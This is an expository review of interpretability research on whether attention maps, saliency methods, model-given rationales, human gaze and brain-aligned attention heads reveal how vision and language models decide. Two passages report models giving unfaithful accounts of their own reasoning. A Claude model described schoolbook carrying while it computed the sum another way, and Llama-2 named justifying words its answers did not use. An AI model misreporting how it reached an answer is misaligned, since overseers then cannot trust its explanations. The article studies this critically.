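Later researchers have mostly stopped arguing about attention in general and instead test particular cases by deleting text. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes how Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the model's decision changed. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient identified the decisive words better than the weight alone. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still defends attention as a partial explanation, in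 a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. It supports the claim by removing the sentences with the most attention and checking whether the predictions change.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model was told not to use a certain word but sometimes used it anyway. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word received 1.1% of the attention when the model used it and 1.2% when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. Attention weights show where a model draws information from but not what it does with that information, so they can be nearly identical when the outcomes are opposite.

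### Asking language models for their reasons

Language models can also produce explanations in words, so researchers can ask them to mark the reasons for their answers, as people do. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to name the most important words in a text, and also computed attribution maps for the three open models. They scored both kinds of explanation on agreement with human rationales and on faithfulness, which they measured by hiding the marked words and counting how often the model's answer changed.

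One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a sentence about "five children" playing soccer contradicts one about "ten children", and people mark the two numbers. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B after training on this task.

| Words hidden | Agreement with people (F1) | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 0.30 | 22% |
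| Chosen at random | 0.27 | 28% |
| Highest attention weights | 0.29 | 30% |
| Highest input × gradient | 0.49 | 46% |
| Marked by people | – | 51% |

Hiding the words the models named changed fewer answers than hiding random words, partly because the models sometimes named too few words, or words that were not in the text, which left less to hide. Hiding the words people had marked changed the most answers, and the attribution method that agreed best with people was also the most faithful. Once a model had learned the task, it depended on much the same words as people did, which is among the better evidence that agreement can be informative.

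The same model showed a different pattern when it inferred medical specialties from short biographies. The words it named matched people's choices much better than the gradient map did (0.60 against 0.47), but hiding them changed slightly fewer answers than hiding the words the map highlighted (16% against 19%). The gap in changed answers is only about three biographies, so the safest conclusion is that the much closer match with people brought no gain in faithfulness.

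The clearest failure came before training, when the researchers asked Llama-2-7B which words justified the correct answer about a pair of sentences. Its choices matched people's with an F1 of 0.46, well above the 0.27 for random words. But the model gave almost every pair the same answer, and hiding the entire text changed none of its answers. It could therefore identify words that people gave as reasons even though its own answers did not depend on the text.

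Llama-2 explained the correct answer, which often differed from the one it had given, so its explanations did not strictly describe its own decisions. The result still shows that a model can identify what people would highlight without using that information. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people most closely, but the faithfulness results cover only the three open models.

### How a model adds

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers compared how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59 with the model's own explanation. The model used two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

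The model added 36 and 59 by a different method from the one it described. The method it described was correct, and most people would recognise it as their own. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to add by whatever method gave the right answers.

Other researchers have found further unfamiliar methods of addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, and propose that the models add by rotating these points, like adding hours on a clock. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a module that splits a sum into several smaller ones. For 6 + 8, it computes the remainders when the total is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4, and combines results like these to get the answer.

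Comparing which digits a person and a model use to add 36 and 59 would not reveal how either one adds them. A person who carries the 1 needs all four digits, and so does a model that combines a rough estimate with the last digit. If both marked the digits they had used, their marks would match perfectly.

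## Experiments that train models to match people

Researchers can test whether human-like attention makes a model decide more as people do by training one model's attention to match human attention maps more closely, then checking whether its answers improve too. This is a more direct test than comparing finished models, which can't settle the question because models that match people closely also differ from other models in many other ways.

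### Penalising attention outside the human map

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is large when its answers are wrong. In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed adding a second term to the loss, which grows when the answer depends on parts of the input that people consider irrelevant. They called this being "right for the right reasons". For one image, the loss is

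$$L = -\log \hat p_y + \lambda \sum_i \left[(1-m_i)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k \log \hat p_k\right]^2$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is the probability the network gives to label $k$, $y$ is the correct label and $x_i$ is pixel $i$. The mask $m_i$ is 1 inside the human region and 0 outside it. The first term rewards correct answers. The second penalises the network if small changes to pixels outside the region would change its probabilities. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

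The logarithms stop the network from avoiding the penalty by being very confident. With two labels, let $p$ be the probability of the first and $z$ its log-odds. The gradient of the probability itself is $p(1-p)\,\partial z/\partial x_i$, which nearly vanishes when the network is very confident. The gradient in the penalty is $(1-2p)\,\partial z/\partial x_i$. At $p = 0.99$, the first multiplier is about 0.01 and the second is $-0.98$. However, the penalty vanishes at $p = 0.5$, no matter how much the network depends on the pixel.

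If a network has learned to read digits from a coloured square in the corner, this penalty pushes it to ignore the square and use the digit. But the penalty is zero inside the human region, so a network that recognises animals by their fur can keep doing so.

A network may improve after this kind of training without learning anything from the people who made the maps, because any extra penalty makes it harder to fit the training data closely, which can improve answers on new data. Researchers can check this by repeating the training with sham maps. If a network picks up some human reasoning by matching people's attention, real maps should help more than sham ones.

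| Sham map | What it has in common with real maps | What it means if real maps do better |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | The extra penalty | The locations in the maps matter |
| A human map of another image | The penalty, and habits such as centre bias | Information about this particular image matters |
| A map computed without human data | The penalty, and often the position of important objects | People's maps add something of their own |

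Beating all three would still not prove that the model had learned to reason as people do, since the maps contain only locations.

### Random maps that worked as well as human ones

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this check on networks that answer questions about photographs. They used the VQA-CPv2 benchmark, in which the common answers differ between the training and test questions. Suppose most training questions about sport have the answer "tennis". A network can then do well in training by answering "tennis" without using the picture, but it will fail a test in which most answers are "skiing".

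Two methods, HINT and SCR, had produced large gains on this benchmark. HINT uses the maps that Das and colleagues collected by asking people to sharpen blurred pictures. It penalises a network for ranking the importance of a picture's regions differently from people. SCR identifies important regions from people's written explanations, and penalises a network if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. Shrestha and colleagues applied both methods to the same network, UpDn, with real and sham maps.

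| Maps used in training | Test accuracy with HINT | Test accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed, so irrelevant regions count as important | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Training the network to rely on the wrong parts of the picture helped as much as training it to rely on the right ones. None of the differences between human and sham maps was statistically significant.

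Shrestha and colleagues explain the gains as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. With either method, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. The network had partly lost its bias towards answers that were common in training, which helped because different answers were common in the test. On VQAv2, a benchmark without this change in common answers, training with human maps lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

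They then tried a penalty that uses no maps. It pushes the network to give every possible answer, right or wrong, a score of zero. Applying it to 1% of the training questions raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9%.

Training with human maps made a correct answer more likely to depend most on one of the three most relevant regions. But only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's did so, and accuracy was no higher than with sham maps.

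### Two replies

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accept that the earlier gains persist with random maps, but argue that human maps can help if training asks for more than a match. Their method has four goals:

- The model should answer correctly when it gets only the important regions.
- It should be as uncertain as possible when it gets none of them.
- Its answer should stay the same when unimportant regions change.
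- Its attribution map should match the human map.

They report higher accuracy than strong baselines, both on questions similar to the training data and on questions with a different mix of answers. Only the last of the four goals is about agreement. The other three train the model to respond correctly when its input changes, so the gain supports teaching a model what to depend on more than it supports making its map look human.

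Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, question whether VQA-CPv2 could have revealed a benefit from human maps. If a test requires visual grounding (basing the answer on the relevant objects), models should rarely answer correctly without it. On VQA-CPv2, UpDn answered 36% of the questions correctly with bad grounding and only 14% correctly with good grounding.

Reich and Schultz therefore built a test that is hard to pass without using the image. They edited the list of objects, attributes and positions that a model receives for each picture, for example by turning a cat into a dog, and left the question unchanged. UpDn scored 16.3% with the edited lists. After training on lists that always contained accurate information about the relevant objects, it scored 64.4%. Its accuracy with unedited lists rose only from 40.1% to 41.7%.

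This weakens the case against human attention maps, because a test that models can pass without grounding is a poor way to detect the benefits of grounding. But it is not evidence that human maps help, because the training that worked corrected the model's input and did not match its attention to anyone's. There was therefore no human map to compare with a sham map.

In the same experiment, UpDn had good grounding on 27% of the edited questions before the extra training, but answered more than half of those incorrectly. This fits Reich and Schultz's view that grounding and reasoning are separate requirements for a correct answer.

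### Better maps without better diagnoses

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, studied whether training that helps a network perform better on new data also moves its attribution maps towards the region an expert would mark. They first used artificial images, in which the task was to tell whether there were one or two crosses. In the training images, a small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer. In the test images, the box was in the opposite corner.

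An ordinary network learned to use the box and got the test images wrong, with an AUC of 0. Several kinds of training prevented this, including training with the "right for the right reasons" penalty. In this simple case, across all the networks, those whose maps overlapped more with the crosses also did better on the test.

Viviano and colleagues also trained a network on images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the region around the crosses. This destroyed the box, so the network could not learn to use it. The network did well on the test, but its attribution maps still marked the box. Someone who saw only the maps would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned to use the box as a shortcut. The researchers suggest that filters learned from inside the region can respond to similar features outside it. For example, a filter that detects the edges of a cross may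 also respond to the edges of a box.

They then tried the same methods on two sets of chest X-rays. With the first set, networks had to detect enlarged hearts. Ninety per cent of the patients with the condition came from one collection of X-rays in training and from another in the test. With the second, the networks had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the front or the back.

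The table shows how well the networks did on the test and how much their gradient maps overlapped with the human region (IoU). GradMask is a penalty much like the one in "right for the right reasons". ActDiff trains a network to respond the same way to an image when the pixels outside the region are shuffled.

| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
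|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff improved diagnosis the most, though the overlap between its attribution maps and the region people had marked fell slightly. GradMask had the highest overlap but diagnosed pneumonia no better than chance. Viviano and colleagues found no reliable relationship between overlap and performance on the X-rays, and they doubt that attribution maps can show whether a network has learned a shortcut.

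This is probably because these shortcuts affect the whole image, including the human region. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and extreme differences between training and test data, so the relationship may be stronger in other settings.

The human region for enlarged hearts was also very crude. It was the same circle for every patient, and it excluded the edges of the image. If the circle covered 60% of the image, a random map would overlap with it by about 0.43, which is more than the ordinary network's map did. The study had no sham maps, but this circle was close to one because it involved no judgement about individual patients. The pneumonia test is more informative because its regions were boxes around the disease.

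### More human-like attention, equally accurate answers

Results with photographs have been more encouraging. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 image classifiers with people and found that the more accurate networks were generally less human-like. They then developed the neural harmonizer, a training routine that made networks more human-like and more accurate, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

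These experiments measured two things that overlap scores usually don't separate. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which recounts this work, describes the two as finding where the important features are and working out how to combine them into a decision. Testing the second separately improves on using overlap scores alone.

However, the main result compares harmonised networks with ordinary ones, not with networks harmonised to sham maps. It shows that the routine as a whole works, but not how much of the gain in accuracy came from what people had marked and how much came from the extra constraint. In the experiments with HINT and SCR, the extra constraint accounted for the whole gain.

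In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from Google that could already classify photographs, to match human attention maps. Knights adjusted only the model's self-attention weights, about a third of the total. The maps came from a collection that uses mouse movements as a substitute for eye fixations. Knights also ran a good sham control, repeating the training with each photograph paired with the map of a different one.

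The loss had two parts with equal weight:

$$L = \text{MSE}(h, h_{\text{original}}) + \text{KL}(\text{human map}, \text{model's attention})$$

Here $h$ is the model's final summary of the image, from which it chooses a label. The first part, a mean squared error, penalises the model for changing that summary. The second moves its attention closer to the human map.

Training on the real maps made the model's attention significantly more human-like on all five metrics than training on the shuffled maps did. Knights also measured two human preferences by comparing how densely attention fell on different kinds of object. A positive number means a preference for the first kind.

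| Preference | People | Original model | Shuffled maps | Real maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living over non-living things | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Small over large objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |

The real maps had a specific effect, but the model remained far from human on both measures. Its accuracy did not change on ordinary photographs, distorted photographs or objects seen from unusual angles. Knights presents this as good news because human-like attention makes a model easier to interpret without reducing its accuracy.

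But the same result is also evidence against inferring how a model makes decisions from where it attends. The model's attention became more like people's, while it classified photographs about as well as before. This was partly by design, since the loss discouraged changes to the summary the model uses to produce its answers. Still, it shows that a model's attention can move closer to people's while the basis for its decisions stays much the same. The model could have given different answers with similar accuracy, so it would be useful to know whether its mistakes also became more like people's.

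Knights argues that the switch from preferring large objects to small ones reflects a real change in the model's representations, because size was never an explicit part of the training. I think this is the weakest step in the argument, because the human maps favour small objects, so a model that only learned to copy them would acquire the same preference.

The procedure also failed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%.

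### Chest X-ray models trained on gaze

Radiologists' gaze could be especially useful for training, because it shows where experts look for signs of disease. *Seeing Like Radiologists* describes CoGaze, a model trained on about 240,000 chest X-rays, of which only 1,711 came with gaze recordings. For those, the training matched each sentence a radiologist dictated to the parts of the image they were looking at.

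The researchers used F1 to score the findings in the model's written reports. Adding gaze to a basic version of the training raised the score from 0.507 to 0.522. In the full version, the score rose with the number of recordings, from 0.489 with 18 to 0.507 with 182, 0.517 with 856 and 0.525 with all 1,711.

This steady rise suggests that the recordings contain something useful, but the main experiments include no sham gaze for comparison. Each recording comes with the radiologist's dictated sentences, so more gaze means more text to learn from. Pairing the same sentences with gaze from another patient's X-ray would separate the effect of the gaze from the effect of the text. The gain is also small compared with the effect of technical choices. With the same recordings, the score ranged from 0.503 to 0.525 depending on the formula used to compare gaze with the model's map.

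Leaving out the patient's symptoms and medical history lowered the score from 0.525 to 0.499, a larger effect than leaving out gaze had in the basic version. Radiologists also use this information, which a gaze map of the X-ray cannot contain.

*Seeing Through Experts Eyes* trained its model, GazeX, to locate where radiologists looked for a given finding, follow their gaze through the image, and put shuffled gaze sequences back in order. The shuffling was part of the training and not a sham control, since the correct order was always the target.

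The researchers trained Qwen2-VL, the general model GazeX was built on, to locate the same gaze regions, then compared the two models. The positions GazeX predicted had a correlation of 0.63 with radiologists' gaze both horizontally and vertically, compared with 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically for Qwen2-VL. Removing any of the three exercises made GazeX's diagnoses less accurate.

These results show that GazeX learned from the exercises where radiologists look and that the exercises helped with diagnosis, but not that the gaze itself caused the improvement. The exercises also linked images to findings and reports, so removing an exercise also removed that training. A useful control would pair each finding with the gaze recorded for another patient with the same finding. If GazeX did just as well, it would only have learned from the gaze where each disease usually appears.

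### Driving agents trained on gaze

In *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents*, Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues (2019) recorded people's gaze as they drove in virtual reality and trained a network to predict it. They then used the predictions to black out parts of the road scene before showing it to driving agents. The agents had to reproduce the steering, throttle and brake commands of an automated driver.

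| What the agent received | Average error |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 0.0153 |
| Only the places where people would look in this image | 0.0168 |
| Only the places where people look on average | 0.0385 |
| The whole image and the blacked-out one | 0.0114 |

The average-gaze mask is a sham control. The agent that used it did much worse than the agent with a mask made for each image, so the predicted gaze kept nearly everything the agent needed. But hiding the rest of the scene did not make the agent better than one that received the whole image.

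Only the last agent did better than the agent given the whole image, with an error 25.5% lower. Some of this gain may come from its larger network, since it had a second branch to process the second image. It had no sham control; the right comparison would have been an agent with two branches and an average-gaze mask.

Whatever its cause, the gain is not evidence that the agent makes decisions as people do. Human gaze, if it helped, helped the agent imitate an automated driver that followed programmed rules and knew the exact position of every other vehicle.

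*AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the content of human attention maps can matter. The study also predicted gaze from recordings of people driving in virtual reality, here 20 of them. It used the predictions to guide the self-attention of an agent that learned by trial and error when to accelerate and brake. The guidance applied only to the first 500 steps of training.

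On unfamiliar roads, the guided agent followed another car without crashing in 62% of trials, compared with 18% for an agent without guidance. For left turns, the figures were 65% and 33%. Zhuang and colleagues did not test sham maps in these two tasks, but they did in four scenes where other vehicles hid a pedestrian or a car. One sham map was random, and the other was a class activation map, which comes from a network's internal responses rather than human gaze.

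| Guidance | Pedestrian, first scene | Pedestrian, second scene | Car, first scene | Car, second scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 66% | 72% | 84% | 79% |
| Class activation map | 63% | 63% | 83% | 77% |
| Random | 23% | 43% | 72% | 65% |
| None | 21% | 59% | 75% | 70% |

The agent did better when guided by human gaze than by random maps in all four scenes, so the extra penalty alone can't explain the gain. This differs from HINT and SCR, where the penalty alone did explain it. Random maps made the agent worse than no guidance in three scenes, which exaggerates the gap between human gaze and random maps, but human gaze also led to better results than no guidance in all four.

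The class activation maps gave an average success rate of 72%, compared with 75% for human gaze. Success rates varied by several percentage points or more between training runs, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The agent probably improved because it learned early on to use the parts of the scene that contained pedestrians and cars, and it could learn this without human gaze.

Zhuang and colleagues also report that agents with more human-like attention earned higher rewards in the left-turn task, but the relationship was not significant in the car-following task. Both analyses combined guided and unguided agents, so the results partly reflect that guidance raised both reward and agreement with human attention.

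The guided agent's attention also differed from people's. In the left-turn task, cars received 33.5% of its attention, compared with 22.0% in the predicted maps of human attention. Once the guidance stopped, the agent could shift its attention to whatever earned the most reward, and some of its success may have come from attending less like a person.

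## Experiments that remove the human-like parts of a model

Training changes a model in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell whether more human-like attention caused an improvement. Researchers can instead remove the most human-like parts of a trained model and measure how much worse it performs. If those parts matter, removing them should reduce performance more than removing parts at random.

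Attribution maps first need a similar test. If a map shows what a network has learned to rely on, destroying what the network learned should change the map.

### Maps of randomised networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used two methods to remove what a model learns from correctly labelled images. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. They also trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. The researchers tested several attribution methods on a classifier of everyday photographs and on smaller networks for digits and clothes.

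| Method | What happened to the map when the weights were random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the two methods above, multiplied) | Hardly changed |
| Integrated Gradients, input × gradient | Signs changed, but the object's outline stayed visible |

The outline is still visible in the last row because both methods multiply by the input, so a white digit stands out from its black background even if the gradients are random.

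Guided backpropagation behaves more like an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. Adebayo and colleagues explained why edges appear in gradient-based maps of a simple network with one layer and one filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the filter's nearby responses are switched on. In a uniform area, they are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some are on and others are off, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random.

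Edges in a picture are fairly good predictors of where people look. In the comparison by Langlois and colleagues, guided backpropagation maps matched human attention much better than Grad-CAM maps did, but some of that advantage may come from edges in the pictures rather than from anything the networks had learned.

Later work has made the randomisation tests look less decisive. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared them with an occlusion test that replaced the patches a map marked as most important with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than gradients or Integrated Gradients, whereas the randomisation test ranked them the other way round. Binder and colleagues found two reasons for the conflict.

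One problem with the randomisation test is that it favours noisy maps. A method passes if its maps before and after randomisation have little in common, which is true of any two maps of random speckles. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which helps gradient methods pass.

Randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change higher up can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. Strongly active features also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two equally large groups of features feed into one unit, and every feature in one group is at least ten times as active as any in the other. With random weights, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is only about 3%.

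Binder and colleagues still agree that a map should change when the model's behaviour does. They recommend using the test to check whether randomisation has any effect, but not to rank the methods that pass.

The outcome also depends on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), each image contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and different networks learned to label one or the other. Guided backpropagation passed this test because its maps marked the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's maps. When an image contains only one object, there may be little else for any map to mark.

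Researchers have since applied the tests to other models, including in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomisation as a measure of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. Adebayo and colleagues also cite work on the fragility of attribution maps, which can change while a model's predictions stay the same.

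### Using human gaze to explain a model

If existing maps are unreliable, a gaze map might describe a model better. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* by treating people's gaze maps as if they were explanations of a model. In the deletion test, they removed parts of an image step by step, starting with the places people had looked at most, and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. In the insertion test, they started with a black image and put those places back first. If a map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

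For object detection, Liu and colleagues used Yolo-v5s and Faster R-CNN, both trained on 69,400 driving images. People searched two sets of 160 driving scenes for vehicles, with 49 viewers for one set and 27 for the other. In most of the insertion tests, the viewers' gaze maps were more faithful to the detectors than the attribution maps were, although the viewers knew nothing about how the detectors worked. Gaze maps also did better in the deletion test for Yolo-v5s. For Faster R-CNN, two attribution methods appeared to do better than gaze in that test, but the researchers distrust the result because those methods' maps broke up into grid-like fragments.

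The image classification experiment used 144 photographs from 18 categories, such as zebra, harp and pizza. The gaze maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM's maps. Gaze was more faithful when people were explaining a label than when they were naming the object, perhaps because people look at just enough to name an object but look for everything relevant when they explain the label.

The researchers then developed a method that makes attribution maps look more like gaze maps. It leaves the model unchanged and has only eight adjustable numbers, which control how much to blur the maps and how to weight positive and negative values. The more human-like maps were also more faithful for the detectors, but usually slightly less faithful for the classifiers.

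Both results can hold because each depends on the attribution maps that the gaze maps are compared with. For example, a gaze map that covers 70% of what a model relies on would do better than an attribution map that finds 50% and worse than one that finds 90%. Grad-CAM was designed for classifiers and already described them fairly well. The attribution maps for the detectors were much worse, and often marked only tiny spots on a vehicle or areas unrelated to any vehicle.

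The tasks also differ. Detection requires both people and models to locate the vehicles, but a classifier can use anything in the picture that predicts the label, and a person might recognise a zebra from part of its flank.

The test by Liu and colleagues supports the idea that people and detectors depend on similar places in an image. It doesn't show whether they use similar features, as the researchers suggest they may, because deleting part of a car removes its shape, colour and texture together. The link between resemblance and faithfulness was also weak across individual images, with correlations of 0.18 for Yolo-v5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN in the insertion test, and close to zero in the deletion test.

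Most of the improvement for detectors came from blurring:

| Detector | Adjustments to the map | Correlation with gaze | Insertion score (higher is more faithful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yolo-v5s | None | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| Yolo-v5s | Blurring only | 0.668 | 0.081 |
| Yolo-v5s | All | 0.691 | 0.084 |
| Faster R-CNN | None | 0.535 | 0.056 |
| Faster R-CNN | Blurring only | 0.640 | 0.132 |
| Faster R-CNN | All | 0.720 | 0.129 |

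For Faster R-CNN, the adjustments other than blurring made the maps considerably more like human gaze but no more faithful. Blurring probably helped because it joined scattered spots into regions that covered whole vehicles. The researchers used the gaze data to choose how much to blur, but they could have used faithfulness tests instead, without any human data.

An earlier conference version, *Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports that one of the attribution methods was more faithful to Yolo-v5s than gaze was when only a small part of the image had been deleted. That method identified some of the detector's key features, while gaze covered more of what the detector used overall.

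### Removing the heads that resemble brain activity

To test whether the human-like parts of a model matter, researchers have to remove them. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) did this with 17 language models in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, using a puzzle that people had also solved.

In the human version, seven icons follow a pattern and the participant chooses the eighth from four options. For example, after AAABAAA, the answer is B. The puzzles used eight such patterns. The human data came from an earlier experiment that recruited 25 people and used 400 different puzzles, spread over five sessions. It recorded eye movements and EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

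The language models' puzzles used words instead of icons. For example, the answer to "pen pen pen cup pen pen pen" is "cup". Each puzzle came after three solved examples of the same pattern. The models had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and most belonged to the Llama and Qwen families. Their accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 87.5%.

The researchers scored every attention head in each model. Llama-3.1-70B, the model they studied first, has 5,120 heads. A head's output is a list of numbers and an EEG signal is a wave, so the two cannot be compared directly. The researchers instead compared which patterns produced similar responses in each. For every pair of patterns $p$ and $q$, they computed

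$$D^{\text{brain}}_{pq} = 1 - r(e_p, e_q), \qquad D^{\text{head}}_{pq} = 1 - \bar v_p \cdot \bar v_q$$

Here $e_p$ is the average EEG wave for pattern $p$ from 17 frontal electrodes in the 600 milliseconds after the eyes land on an icon, and $r$ is the Pearson correlation. $\bar v_p$ is the head's average output for the pattern, after scaling each output to length one. The eight patterns make 28 pairs. A head's brain score is the rank correlation between its 28 values and the 28 from the EEG, so it is high when patterns that produce similar EEG waves also produce similar outputs from the head.

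Two other scores used no human data:

- The patching score estimates how much a head contributes to the answer. The researchers scrambled the pattern in a prompt, inserted the head's usual output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For most models, they used a faster approximation based on gradients.
- The concept score is high if a head gives similar outputs for the same pattern in English words, German words and symbols, and with or without multiple-choice options.

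The correlation between a head's brain score and its patching score was close to zero, averaging 0.017 across the 17 models and never exceeding 0.077. The brain score's correlation with the concept score averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in all the Llama models and negative in the Qwen models trained to follow instructions.

The researchers then removed progressively more heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones, by setting their outputs to zero. They compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from removing the same number of heads in five random orders. Two of the rankings below rely on attention to repeated symbols or to the odd one out, which the researchers derived separately.

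| Order of removal | Largest loss beyond random removal | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Highest concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Most attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Most attention to the odd one out | 0.3 points or less | – |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 attention heads with the highest patching scores, about 2.4% of the total, cut accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the level expected from guessing. Removing heads chosen by brain score reduced accuracy little more than removing heads at random.

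The gap between 42.6 and 12.8 is less surprising than it looks, because the patching score selects heads for their effect on the answer and the brain score does not. Random removal is a fairer comparison for the brain score. Over the first 30% of heads removed, taking out the brain-aligned heads did more damage than taking out random ones in 15 of the 17 models. Brain alignment therefore gave some indication of which heads were important, though a weak one.

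This experiment measured resemblance to the brain and performance on the same kind of puzzle, then removed the parts that resembled the brain. It is therefore a more direct test than earlier comparisons of models and brains, which often treated similarity as a sign of shared computation despite the logical objection to that inference.

### Heads whose attention shifts as human gaze does

The study also made an exploratory comparison between the models' attention and where people looked. This is separate from the EEG result because it used different human data and mostly different attention heads.

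The researchers started with the 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that had the highest brain scores and grouped them by where they attended. Nine heads, which they called novelty heads, attended more to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Seven attended more to repeated symbols, and the remaining four formed a third group. The researchers used the average profile of each of the two larger groups as a template, then ranked every head in every model by how well it matched each template.

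Novelty heads were no more common among the most brain-aligned heads than among all heads, so removing novelty heads is not the same as removing brain-aligned ones. Across the models, novelty heads made up 44.4% of the 20 heads with the highest brain scores and 46.7% of all heads.

The gaze map recorded how long people looked at each of the seven visible icons in each of the eight patterns, which gives 56 values. The researchers compared it with the average attention of the 1% of heads that best matched each template. At first neither kind of head matched the gaze map, with correlations of −0.05 for novelty heads and −0.09 for repetition heads.

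Subtracting the average attention at each position removed any general preference for a position, such as the fourth symbol, and left only how attention changed from one pattern to another. The correlation rose to 0.37 for novelty heads and was positive in all 17 models. For repetition heads it was −0.29, and negative in all 17. So the novelty heads' attention shifted between patterns in a similar way to people's, although they did not attend to the same positions overall.

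Yet removing these heads damaged models less than removing random ones. Removing 30% of the heads this way left accuracy 14 points higher than random removal did. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 top-ranked novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically left it below 50%.

A random selection of 800 heads would include about 20 of the 125 that matter most, as measured by patching scores. Removing a set with far fewer of these heads would do less damage than removing a random set, which may be why removing the novelty heads had so little effect.

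The novelty heads did not seem to be specialised for some other job either. Pinier and colleagues ran eight further tests on Llama-3.1-70B, including retrieving a fact from a text and working out what a pronoun refers to. In seven of them, removing the novelty heads did less damage than a typical removal of randomly chosen heads. In the eighth, the damage was within the range caused by random removals.

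It is unclear why people and novelty heads favoured the same symbol, because in five of the eight patterns the symbol that appears only once is also the answer. The correlation between novelty heads and gaze averaged 0.47 on those five and 0.12 on the other three. People may have looked at the symbol because it was unusual or because they had worked out that it was the answer.

Heads with high patching scores also attended to that symbol in the same five patterns, so some necessary heads and some unnecessary ones attended to the same place. This is the study's clearest evidence against judging a part of a model by where it attends.

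### How far the removal results reach

A separate test in the paper's appendix complicates the claim that novelty heads are dispensable. The researchers removed 130 novelty heads from Llama-3.1-70B, taken from roughly the same layers as the 130 strongest repetition heads. Accuracy fell by 15 points, compared with 5.5 points when they removed the repetition heads. Removing the 800 top-ranked novelty heads had lowered accuracy by only 8 points.

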